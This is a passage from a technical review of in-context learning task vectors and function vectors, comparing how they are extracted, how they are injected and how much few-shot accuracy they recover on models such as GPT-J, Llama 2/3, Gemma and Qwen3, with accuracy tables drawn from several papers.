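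Adding the whole sum at one layer is another simplification. Two of the ten heads used for GPT-J are in layers 12 and 24, but their outputs are added at layer 9, earlier than the model would normally produce them. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average at its own layer. Accuracy without demonstrations was about the same for most of the six tasks they compared, but lower for English to French and higher for the past tense. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) later reported an average accuracy of 0.570 for adding the averages separately and 0.442 for the summed vector.

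Todd and colleagues added the vector at a layer about a third of the way through the model because this worked well in practice. Accuracy fell sharply when they added it later than about two thirds of the way through, perhaps because too few layers remained to work out the answer to the query. A vector added at the last layer would favor the same words whatever the query was.

For antonyms on GPT-J, adding the function vector gave 48.2% accuracy without demonstrations, about twice the accuracy from adding the average hidden state. When the answer may take several tokens, as in ordinary sentences, the vector is added at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generates. With the prompt 'The word "x", means', this raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

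### Why the layer average does so much worse

Todd and colleagues separately added two vectors to GPT-J, each computed from correct ten-shot prompts. Across the six main tasks, the average hidden state raised zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 9.5%, and the function vector raised it to 57.5%. Selecting the heads for the function vector therefore made a large difference under these conditions.

However, the comparison puts the average hidden state at a disadvantage because it uses layer 9, which suits function vectors. The average hidden state reached 24.3% on antonyms at layer 12, so its best layer may be later. The difference would probably have been smaller if each vector had been added at its own best layer.

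Todd and colleagues also added the average hidden state to the existing one instead of replacing it. A complete hidden state contains much more than the task, including information about the last token and the prompt format. The new prompt's hidden state already contains similar information, so adding the average largely duplicates it. Each attention head and MLP also rescales its input to a standard size, so the sum of two hidden states acts like their average, with the task at roughly half its original strength. A function vector leaves out most of the duplicated information.

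Hendel and colleagues' task vector reached 68% on antonyms in GPT-J, which suggests that a hidden state can work much better as a replacement. The word lists and prompt formats were different, so the 68% isn't directly comparable with 24.3% or 48.2%. GPT-J already got 43% of antonyms right on the bare query in their experiment, but it can't have got more than 33% right in Todd and colleagues' experiment, because its average over six tasks was 5.5%.

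The comparison shows that a vector built from selected heads works far better than a hidden-state vector when added at layer 9. It doesn't show that hidden states lack the task information, or that function vectors are better than task vectors when each is used with its own procedure.

Researchers still use the average hidden state because it is easy to compute. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) average the hidden states of the arrows over many prompts and add the result at layer 12, a middle layer of Google's Gemma 1 2B. They call this average a task vector, although it is closer to the average that Todd and colleagues started from than to a hidden state copied from one prompt.

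Using every arrow gives more data from each prompt. In "hot → cold, up → down, big →", the text up to the second arrow is itself a one-shot prompt, with one complete demonstration and a query. The first arrow has no demonstration before it, so a vector taken there can't contain much about the task.

### Replacing and adding

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write both kinds of injection as one equation:

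h_l ← α h_l + λ v

Task vectors use α = 0 and function vectors use α = 1. The coefficient λ scales the vector and is normally 1.

Replacing the hidden state with θ requires no choice of scaling factor. The model produced θ at the same layer, so θ already has a normal size for that position. A function vector is built from the outputs of ten heads and can be small compared with a complete hidden state, so Da Silva and colleagues also tried multiplying function vectors by factors from 0.5 to 64.

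The drawback of replacing is that it removes the information about the new query already stored at the last token. In "big →", the arrow may hold information about "big" before layer L, and θ overwrites this with information about "fast". The later layers then have to retrieve "big" from its own position.

This matters more for longer answers. Replacing the hidden state at every generated token would erase the information about the partial answer stored at that position. The one-token tasks that Hendel and colleagues used avoid this problem.

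### What each procedure costs

Extracting a task vector takes one run of the model, which produces the hidden states of all layers. Most of the computation goes into choosing the layer L. With 50 development queries on GPT-J, testing all 28 layers takes 1,400 runs on very short prompts.

The head search for a function vector takes much more compute. For GPT-J, it takes 201,600 runs (448 heads × 25 prompts × 18 tasks), each on a prompt with ten demonstrations. With the same number of prompts, Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, would take 2.3 million runs.

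Pham and colleagues timed this search on a single NVIDIA RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card. For Llama 3.1 8B, they could test all the heads on 1.63 prompts per minute. At that speed, 450 prompts would take about four and a half hours. Their prompts contained a short instruction instead of demonstrations, so prompts with ten demonstrations each would take somewhat longer.

Faster searches estimate every head's effect at once using gradients, which describe how the output would respond to small changes in each head. The method Pham and colleagues used was about 500 times as fast but mostly selected different heads. On Llama 3.1 70B, another gradient method selected 90–95% of the full search's top heads, according to *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026).

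If the same heads serve every task, the search is needed only once per model. After that, computing the averages for a new task's function vector takes about 100 runs. Wang and colleagues instead search for heads separately for each model and task.

### What the experimenter needs to know

Both procedures need worked examples of the task. A task vector also requires correct answers to the development queries, but not to the dummy query. A handful of demonstrations and a few dozen other labeled queries are enough to try the method.

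To extract a function vector, the experimenter needs the correct answer to every query in the 100 prompts, because Todd and colleagues keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. The search for heads also requires correct answers, along with a collection of other tasks if the heads are to work across tasks. If the model almost never answers correctly with demonstrations, there won't be enough prompts to average. The experimenter can extract a task vector from a prompt that the model fails on, but would have little reason to expect it to help.

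The experimenter also has to decide how far to trust settings from earlier models. A task vector requires tuning only the layer, but a function vector also requires tuning the number of heads and possibly the strength. Da Silva and colleagues tried eight head counts, from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths. Testing every combination at every layer of a 32-layer model would mean 2,048 settings, compared with 32 for a task vector.

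They tuned the settings this way because the original ones may not suit other models. Even with tuning, both methods gave highly variable results across 36 models from 14 families, and some models did not improve at all. If a vector fails on a new model with the settings used for GPT-J, it is worth trying other layers, numbers of heads and strengths before concluding that the model has no usable vector for the task.

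## Changes to the method that raise accuracy

Researchers have since changed almost every step of the two original procedures, including where they insert the vector, which attention heads contribute to it and which prompts they use to compute it. In most of these variants, the vector still consists of activations the model computed while processing a prompt. Training a vector on labeled examples, however, can add information that didn't come from the model.

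### Returning each head's output to its own place

Pham and colleagues put each head's average output back at that head, instead of injecting the sum of the averages at one layer. They compared the two approaches on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, with 20 heads per model and more than 40 short tasks. Their method gave higher accuracy on queries without examples in every comparison, by up to 0.156 averaged over the tasks.

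This change requires almost no extra work, because it uses the same averages and there is no injection layer to choose. Pham and colleagues injected the sum at the best layer for each model, so poor placement of the sum can't explain the gain.

They suggest that the gain comes from adding each output where the model normally produces it. If so, summing should lower accuracy most for heads far from the injection layer. But *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports no such pattern in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Summing lowered accuracy by 0.125 for heads in layers 12 to 15 and by 0.130 for heads in layers 6 to 9, even though the first group was much farther from the injection layer. The improvement seems real, but its cause is unclear.

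### Choosing heads with gradients

The faster search that Pham and colleagues used, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), needs only one forward and one backward pass per prompt. LRP starts from the correct answer and works backward through the model, dividing credit for that answer among the components that contributed.

To find heads that carry the task, Pham and colleagues look at the words in an instruction that define it. In "Predict the country of the capital city", one such word is "country". Each head gets the score

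ρ_h = Σ_(j∈J) max( R(A_h,j | y), 0 )

Here J is the set of task-defining tokens, A_h,j is head h's attention from the end of the prompt to token j, and R is the relevance of that attention to the correct answer y. A head scores highly if its attention to the task-defining tokens helps produce the correct answer.

On all three models, choosing heads by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave higher accuracy than choosing them by causal indirect effect, by up to 0.194. On Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors worked reasonably well for capitalization and translation only with the LRP heads.

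These gains apply when all tasks share one set of heads. When Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, the causal search did about as well as LRP, so the main benefit of LRP for a single task is speed.

The method also requires marking the task-defining words in each instruction by hand, which Pham and colleagues did by deleting words until the task was no longer clear. A prompt made only of demonstrations has no such words, so a user would have to choose other tokens to trace.

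### Comparing heads with their usual output

Another fast method doesn't require instructions or shuffled labels. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* compares a head's output on task prompts with the output expected from its average behavior on ordinary text. For prompts that end in a colon, the difference is

r_h = z̄_h(task) − ẑ_h(corpus)

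The first term is the head's average output at the final colon of the few-shot prompts, and the second is its expected output at a colon in general. The method selects the ten heads with the largest differences between the two. It requires one run per task prompt, plus a pass through a large body of text that can be reused for every task.

The differences can also replace the raw averages when building the vector. A raw average includes whatever the head usually adds after a colon, and the subtraction removes it. Choosing between two ways of selecting heads and two ways of building the vector gives four combinations. Their accuracies on Gemma 2 2B, with the sum injected at one layer, were:

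| Task | Causal heads, raw averages | Causal heads, differences | Mean-field heads, raw averages | Mean-field heads, differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
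| Average | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Mean-field selection takes much less compute than causal selection but is unreliable. It chose far better heads for French translation and the past tense, but nearly useless ones for capitals and currencies. Subtracting the usual output helped more consistently with the causally selected heads, raising accuracy on five of the six tasks and leaving the sixth unchanged. With the mean-field heads, it slightly lowered average accuracy.

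Each accuracy comes from 120 answers, with a margin of error between 0.03 and 0.09, so the largest differences are not due to chance. But on GPT-J, all four combinations were within 0.03 of each other on each of the three tasks. The choice of heads therefore matters much more on some models than on others.

### Near misses among the failed antonyms

Pham and colleagues also listed all 41 antonym queries that the model still got wrong with their best method, which combines LRP with returning each average to its own head:

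| Type of answer | Number | Example: input → answer (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym of the expected word | 17 | goodness → bad (evil) |
| Possible start of a valid antonym | 9 | polite → imp (rude) |
| Synonym or variant of the input | 6 | huge → enormous (tiny) |
| Copy of the input | 3 | necessity → necessity (luxury) |
| Other related or wrong word | 6 | mainland → overseas (island) |

They count the first two groups, 26 answers in all, as near misses. The token "imp", for instance, could be the start of "impolite". Accepting all 26 raises accuracy to 0.96. If the remaining 15 failures are 4% of the queries, there were about 375 queries, and the strict accuracy was about 0.89.

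Some of these answers count as near misses only on a generous reading. For "fit", the model answered "not", which is hardly a prefix, and for "fascism" it answered "anti" when the expected answer was "democracy". Still, the expected word had an average rank of 4.3 among the model's predictions for the 41 queries, so it was often near the top even when the model answered wrongly.

Strict scoring understates how often the vector produces an opposite. But it also counts near misses as wrong when the model is given demonstrations, so the analysis doesn't show that the vector closes more of the gap to few-shot accuracy.

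The result was less encouraging on a longer example, where Pham and colleagues injected an English-to-Spanish vector after the sentence "I love Yellowstone National Park." With the standard function vector, the model replied in English. With their method, it wrote "Me too!" and then asked in Spanish whether the reader liked Yellowstone, but it still didn't translate the sentence.

### Taking the vector from an instruction

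Function vectors can be extracted from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", instead of demonstrations. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on 50 tasks with 12 models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

To build function vectors from instructions, researchers had Llama 3.1 405B write many instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. They then averaged the attention heads' outputs over 100 prompts, each with an instruction and a query that the model answered correctly. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so the search for heads used uninformative text of similar length and probability: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks.

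Injecting the resulting vectors raised accuracy on the bare query from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Davidson and colleagues also measured how well the models did with the instructions themselves, which gives the baseline that most earlier studies lacked:

| Model | Bare query | Ten demonstrations | Average of the five best instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
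| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a vector that reached 50% accuracy would close 0.55 of the gap between the bare query and either kind of full prompt. Anyone who can write the instruction would get much higher accuracy by putting it in the prompt. The instructions in the table are the best of many, though, so a single hurried attempt might do worse.

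Instruction vectors are more useful for studying how models represent tasks. The 20 heads with the strongest effects for instructions and the 20 for demonstrations had seven heads in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in the Llama 3.1 8B models. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of the heads differ. The average effect of the top 20 heads was about two to five times as large for demonstrations, which suggests that the effect is spread across more heads when the task comes from an instruction.

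Anyone reusing a published list of heads selected with demonstrations may therefore miss much of what an instruction contributes. When Davidson and colleagues combined heads selected with one kind of prompt and average activations from the other, accuracy fell. It usually fell less when the heads came from instructions and the averages from demonstrations than the other way round.

Adding both an instruction vector and a demonstration vector usually worked better than adding either alone. Some of that gain came from the larger size of the combined vector, since adding the same vector twice did about as well on some models. A researcher should therefore try strengthening one of the vectors before concluding that the two carry different information.

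In OLMo 2, the training that turns the base model into an assistant also made instruction vectors more effective. They improved after supervised fine-tuning on example responses and again after training on preferences between responses. The final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.

Injecting the fine-tuned version's instruction vector into the base model raised accuracy in three of the five base models, nearly to the level the fine-tuned model reached with the same vector. The two Llama 3.2 base models gained little or nothing. The vector contains activations from the fine-tuned model, which has different weights, so it may add something the base model never learned to compute.

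### Averaging several positions in one prompt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an earlier improvement by using more of the information in a few-shot prompt. In *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, they recorded the attention outputs at the last arrow in every layer up to layer L. They called this collection a state vector and used it to replace the arrow's attention outputs on a new query.

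Used on its own, a state vector should have the same effect as a task vector from layer L. In GPT-J and Llama 2, the arrow token has the same initial hidden state in every prompt, so the same attention outputs up to layer L produce the same hidden state there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two vectors may be functionally equivalent, so any improvement has to come from combining several state vectors.

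They record a state vector V_i at each of the last N arrows and take the average:

V̄ = (1/N) Σ_i V_i

Like averaging over prompts, this should weaken the information about the particular word before each arrow.

Averaging the activations improved accuracy on queries without examples by a mean of 10.2% on Llama 2 7B and 5.9% on GPT-J across six datasets. The results also varied less with the choice of demonstrations and dummy query. Because all the activations come from the same run, averaging them requires very little extra computation.

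The second step treats the difference between neighboring state vectors as the effect of one more demonstration:

E_i = V_i − V_(i−1)

Li and colleagues combine these differences with a momentum rule and add the result to V̄. Momentum, a technique from model training, gives more influence to changes that keep pointing in the same direction. The vector is still a combination of the model's activations, and despite the word "optimization" in the paper's title, the rule doesn't adjust it to make correct answers more likely.

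Another proposed method uses state vectors to handle more demonstrations than fit in one prompt. It divides the demonstrations into groups, extracts a state vector from each group, and injects these vectors at the arrows of a shorter prompt. A final vector taken from the shorter prompt then combines the groups. For a task with 100 demonstrations, this avoids processing all of them at once.

### Training the vector on labeled examples

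Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, did not take the vector from activations at all. They searched for the vector θ that makes the correct answers most likely:

θ* = argmin_θ Σ_(x,y) −log p(y | x, θ)

Here x is a bare query, y is its correct answer, and p(y | x, θ) is the probability of that answer when θ is added to the model's hidden state. Training adjusts θ by gradient descent and keeps the model's weights fixed. If the answer has several tokens, the method averages their log probabilities.

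For antonyms, Yang and colleagues used 240 labeled pairs for training, 160 to decide when to stop and 400 for testing. They tested seven tasks: capitals, antonyms, capitalizing a word's first letter, and four classification benchmarks. These are the average accuracies with each vector injected at the middle layer:

| Model | Task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.3% | 51.8% | 82.5% |
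| Llama 2 13B | 27.7% | 41.6% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.7% | 33.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.6% | 19.5% | 78.7% |

With eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly below 80%, so the trained vector did better than few-shot prompting. On three larger models, the published accuracies also allow us to calculate the share of the gap recovered:

| Model | Bare query | Trained vector | Eight demonstrations | Share |
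|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.5% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 0.86 |
| Yi 34B | 14.8% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 1.00 |

Comparing the methods at the middle layer puts function vectors at some disadvantage, because they usually work better when injected earlier. But the trained vector was also more accurate at every other layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so using a different layer would not reverse the result.

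The difference in data is a larger problem for the comparison with few-shot prompting. The antonym prompt contained eight worked pairs, while the vector was trained on 240, with another 160 used to decide when to stop training. The vector could therefore learn details that eight random demonstrations don't show.

For this reason, it makes more sense to compare a trained vector with other forms of fine-tuning that take little compute. On SST-2, a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews, Yang and colleagues' trained vector reached 92.9% accuracy, while LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights, reached 91.6% with twice as many trainable parameters.

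Training a single vector is also quick. A full round of training and testing on SST-2 took 58 seconds, compared with 91 seconds for the state-vector method. The trained vector was more accurate too, but the comparison probably understates the accuracy of state vectors, because Yang and colleagues injected them into one layer at a time and the method normally uses many.

A trained vector works in more positions than an extracted one. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding a trained vector to the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with less than 3% for either kind of extracted vector. Training separate vectors for each of the last five tokens raised accuracy to 86.4%, but using several layers and five positions together lowered it to 51.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that so many trainable parameters overfit the three simple word tasks.

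### What the training data can add

A trained vector partly encodes which words count as answers. When Yang and colleagues converted a vector trained for layer 24 of Llama 3 8B directly into tokens, the top results were forms of "positive" and "negative", the two labels in SST-2. If a vector only favored both words equally, the model would get about half of a balanced test right. The model reached 92.9% on SST-2 with a vector injected at the first layer, so that vector must also have helped it tell positive reviews from negative ones.

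A vector trained on one task can perform poorly on others. Yang and colleagues trained one on SNLI, a benchmark in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and answers "true", "maybe" or "false". The vector scored 46.2% on RTE, a similar benchmark with only "true" and "false" as answers, and between 0% and 1.3% on the other five tasks.

The 46.2% on RTE is no evidence that the skill transferred, because guessing between two labels would give about 50%. Yang and colleagues interpret the result as generalization between tasks that share labels, but the vector may only have made the model answer "true" or "false".

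Extracted vectors can also benefit from labeled data, since researchers use correct answers to select the heads and the layer, but the data can change a trained vector much more. Choosing 20 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B can convey at most about 139 bits of information. A trained vector for the same model has 4,096 adjustable numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. These figures are upper limits, not estimates of what the training adds, but they show why high accuracy from a trained vector is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability.

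Computing a new vector for every query would make it harder to tell whether the vector represents the task. A vector taken from a prompt that contains the actual query may already include the answer, a problem Hendel and colleagues avoided by using a dummy query. A separately trained network that produces the vector may solve part of the task itself. A fair test would apply each vector to a different query from the same task and check whether the model still answers correctly.

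## Accuracy recovered on tasks with one-word answers

Vectors replace demonstrations best when the answer is a single word or letter. Even then, they recover anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy, depending on the task, the model and the kind of vector.

### Task vectors in 2023

The 80–90% of few-shot accuracy that Hendel and colleagues report for task vectors, against 10–20% for the bare query, is an average over 18 tasks in four categories. Averaging the LLaMA 13B results within each category gives:

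| Category | Tasks | Bare query | Task vector | Demonstrations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and antonyms | 4 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Factual relations | 4 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Letters and lists | 6 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 4 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The word forms are plurals, past tenses and "-ing" forms. The factual tasks ask for a country's capital, a place's continent, a person's native language, or the religion associated with a person or place. If each task had 50 test queries, the standard errors of the shares are between 0.03 and 0.06. The share is therefore probably higher for word forms than for translation, but the two middle categories are too close to rank.

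Accuracy differs widely between tasks, which some of the averages don't show. With the vector, LLaMA 13B always gave the next letter of the alphabet correctly, but it gave the previous letter correctly only 34% of the time. Even with demonstrations, it got the previous letter right only 50% of the time, so much of the error comes from the model rather than the vector. Across all seven models, accuracy on the previous letter with the vector ranged from 22% to 56%.

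When the task was to pick the last letter of a list, every model got at least 92% right with demonstrations. With a vector instead, three models got 98–100% right and the other four got 60–70%. Model size doesn't explain the split, because LLaMA 7B was in the higher-scoring group and LLaMA 13B and 30B were in the lower-scoring one.

For translation, the direction matters. These are the shares for French and Spanish combined:

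| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.93 | 0.72 |

With demonstrations, the Pythia models could translate from English with accuracies between 0.63 and 0.68. On the smallest one, the vector recovered only a quarter of the improvement that demonstrations gave. The LLaMA models show the opposite pattern, with the vector recovering a larger share of the improvement when translating from English. Hendel and colleagues don't discuss the difference, and its cause is unclear.

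### Function vectors on 40 tasks

Todd and colleagues report most of their results for six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals, English to French, the past tense and plurals. Their filter sets few-shot accuracy to 100%, so the shares follow directly from the other two accuracies:

| Model | Bare query | Function vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 0.55 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 0.54 |
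| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 0.82 |

The vector worked much better on Llama 2 70B than on the older GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J but did no better, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Llama 2 was also trained on 2 trillion tokens, while GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were each trained on fewer than 500 billion. These results can't separate the effects of size and training data.

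On 34 additional tasks, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. Todd and colleagues don't give an average for the bare query on these tasks. Subtracting that average could only lower the results, so the shares are at most 0.46 and 0.74.

In a separate test on GPT-J, the vector's accuracy varied widely across the six main tasks: 83.2% for capitals, 70.5% for capitalization, 48.2% for antonyms, 47.0% for plurals, 44.7% for French and 19.7% for the past tense. Task vectors did far better on the past tense, reaching 74% to 100% on the LLaMA and Pythia models. The high share of accuracy that Hendel and colleagues recovered for word forms therefore doesn't carry over to every model and method.

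On four other tasks, adding the vector to GPT-J had little effect:

- giving a synonym;
- classifying a film review as positive or negative;
- naming an athlete's sport;
- changing a word's first letter to lowercase.

Todd and colleagues left out tasks on which few-shot prompting did poorly, so GPT-J could perform the remaining ones from demonstrations. The synonym result may partly reflect strict scoring, which accepts only one synonym per word. GPT-J itself seems weak at lowercasing when given only a vector. In Hendel and colleagues' experiments, it used a task vector to convert 94% of letters to uppercase but only 46% to lowercase, the lowest figure among the seven models.

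Todd and colleagues converted the vectors for the sports and film-review tasks directly into tokens. The top results were "basketball", "football" and "soccer" for sports, and "positive" and "negative" for reviews. The vectors therefore favored the right kind of answer, but this was evidently not enough to make GPT-J output the correct one.

The accuracy gain also depends on the format of the new prompt. Todd and colleagues took vectors from prompts in their usual question-and-answer format and added them to queries without examples in 20 other formats, such as "Input:" and "Output:". Average accuracy on the six tasks rose from 6.2% to 40.0%, a smaller improvement than in the original format. Results varied considerably between formats.

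### Picking an item and then changing it

Many of the 34 additional tasks require GPT-J to pick an answer that is already in the prompt, such as the first item of a list or the only color among animals. Vectors made it pick the correct item much more often.

Todd and colleagues also combined picking with a second step. For "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", for example, the model has to find the last country and name its capital, "Paris". They scored these tasks on all queries, without the filter. Each cell gives ten-shot accuracy followed by accuracy with the function vector:

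| What to do with the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give its antonym | 0.25 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.26 | 0.67 / 0.43 |
| Capitalize it | 0.91 / 0.64 | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.93 |
| Name its capital | 0.32 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.91 |
| Translate it into French | 0.45 / 0.16 | 0.75 / 0.32 | 0.84 / 0.13 |
| Put it in the past tense | 0.89 / 0.18 | 0.96 / 0.22 | 0.98 / 0.93 |
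| Make it plural | 0.90 / 0.28 | 0.89 / 0.43 | 0.98 / 0.69 |

All three models did well on the past-tense task when given demonstrations, but only the largest did well when given a function vector instead. A low score on a small model is therefore weak evidence that function vectors can't convey a task.

The improvement with model size did not hold for French. With the vector, Llama 2 70B translated the last word correctly 13% of the time, less often than the 13-billion-parameter version. With demonstrations it was correct 84% of the time, so the vector recovered at most 0.15 of the gap. On capitals, the same model did better with the vector than with demonstrations.

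### The same vectors in ordinary sentences

To test whether function vectors work outside the "Q:" and "A:" format, Todd and colleagues put the query word into ordinary sentences, such as "When I think of x, I usually", and added the function vector while GPT-J continued the text. With that prompt, the antonym vector raised the proportion of continuations containing the word's opposite from 0% to 61.1%.

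They used the same five sentences for every task except capitals, which had three sentences about countries. These are the averages over the sentences, with the accuracy on bare question-and-answer prompts for comparison:

| Task | Sentence, no vector | Sentence, with vector | Question and answer, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 1.4% | 56.5% | 48.2% |
| Capitalization | 6.8% | 86.8% | 70.5% |
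| Capitals | 11.5% | 66.5% | 83.2% |
| English to French | 0.1% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| Past tense | 0.2% | 49.1% | 19.7% |
| Plurals | 0.1% | 69.8% | 47.0% |

The vectors work outside the format they were extracted from. But the last two columns are not directly comparable, because the scoring for sentences was more lenient and allowed the target word to come a few tokens later. That may explain why the past-tense task scored so much higher in sentences.

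Accuracy also depends on the wording of the sentence. "When I think of x, I usually" worked well for antonyms, but accuracy was only 19.0% with the French translation vector and 16.1% with the past-tense vector. With "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", the same two vectors reached 41.7% and 67.2%. The second wording presents x as a word to define, which is closer to translating it or changing its tense.

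The near-zero accuracies without a vector are expected, since nothing in these sentences indicates that the answer should be an antonym or a translation. One sentence even calls for a synonym, describing the word as "a synonym for" whatever comes next. The antonym vector can override this explicit cue. With it, GPT-J completed the sentence with an opposite 52.7% of the time, for example giving "correct" as a synonym for "erroneous".

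The effect sometimes extended beyond one-word answers like those in the demonstrations. After translating "knight" as "chevalier", GPT-J with the French vector continued in French. This suggests that the vector also made the model more likely to write in French generally.

### Gemma 3 and Qwen3

In 2025, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested task vectors on six newer models. Three were base versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and three were Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion. The 14 simple tasks included antonyms, capitals, French translation, naming the company that makes a product, and picking items from lists.

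For each model and task, the experiment had four steps:

1. Take task vectors from eight-shot prompts that end in a dummy query. Save the hidden state of the final colon, the last token before the answer.
2. Test these vectors on 50 development queries at every third layer, or every sixth layer in the largest Gemma model, and keep the layer with the highest accuracy.
3. Using that layer, take new vectors from prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations.
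4. Inject each vector into bare queries that played no part in choosing the layer, and compare the accuracy with few-shot accuracy for the same number of demonstrations.

Because step 2 fixes the layer, any improvement in step 4 comes from the additional demonstrations and not from a better choice of layer. When Li and colleagues let the layer vary for some of the tasks, the results were very similar.

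On Gemma 3, vectors from longer prompts recovered more accuracy on 12 of the 14 tasks. The two exceptions were counting tasks, on which vectors recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy. The hidden state of a single token can therefore combine information from many demonstrations, at least on most simple tasks.

In Qwen3 models of every size tested, vectors from 32 demonstrations recovered at most half of few-shot accuracy on the two counting tasks, English-to-French translation, and picking the first of five words. The low recovery on the first word is surprising because the same problem didn't appear when the task was to pick the last or middle word.

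French is also the task on which Llama 2 70B did badly with a function vector, and the smaller Pythia models had similar problems translating from English. Translating from English is thus the least reliable of the common word tasks. It worked very well on the LLaMA models, but a good result on one model is only weak evidence that it will work on another.

Li and colleagues also took hidden states from other tokens that appear in every demonstration, such as "Q", "A" and the line break. Injecting these states at the matching tokens of a query without demonstrations restored almost no accuracy on most tasks, even though a simple classifier could identify the task from the same states nearly perfectly.

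### Function vectors on recent Gemma models

Li and colleagues repeated the work with function vectors and got broadly similar results on Qwen3, but they could not get the vectors to work on Gemma 3. They suspect that Gemma 3's hidden states grow so large in later layers that a function vector of normal strength has too little effect.

An experiment on the older Gemma 2 2B fits this explanation. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) multiplies the function vector by 25 before adding it at layer 12. The model has to complete an abstract three-item pattern in which the third item repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule).

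With no examples in the prompt, the vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86% for ABA and from 11% to 89% for ABB. Few-shot accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the vector recovered at least 0.86 of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy for ABA and 0.88 for ABB. Random vectors of the same size left accuracy at 0.5%, so the vector's size alone doesn't explain the gains.

The vector supplied the rule, but the model still had to find the item to repeat. Disabling nine attention heads that normally retrieve this item reduced accuracy with the vector to 13% for ABA and 29% for ABB.

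### Classification

Vectors usually recover less accuracy on classification tasks. In Kwon and colleagues' tests on eight benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.5% with the query alone and 82.7% with 30 demonstrations. A function vector raised the average from 63.5% to 66.8%, and a task vector raised it to 70.8%. These increases are 0.17 and 0.38 of the gain from demonstrations.

Most of the function vector's small improvement came from TREC, a benchmark in which the model classifies questions by the type of answer they require. The vector raised accuracy there from 49.4% to 69.1%. On the other seven benchmarks together, it closed only 5% of the gap.

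The task vector helped on more tasks. It recovered about half of the gap on news topics, encyclopedia categories, hate speech and question types, but only 0.07 of the gap on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and 0.10 and 0.15 on two sets of film reviews. Film reviews are not always difficult for task vectors, since on the older LLaMA-2-13B they recovered 0.66 and 0.57 of the gap on the same two sets.

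Part of the contrast with word tasks probably comes from the scoring. On a word task, a vector can improve accuracy a great deal just by indicating what kind of answer to give. Here the scoring considers only the allowed labels, so the vector can improve accuracy only by helping the model choose between them.

Kwon and colleagues' own method reached 75.5%, a share of 0.62, but it doesn't use one vector for the whole task. It computes a new vector for each query x:

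v(x) = W h(x)

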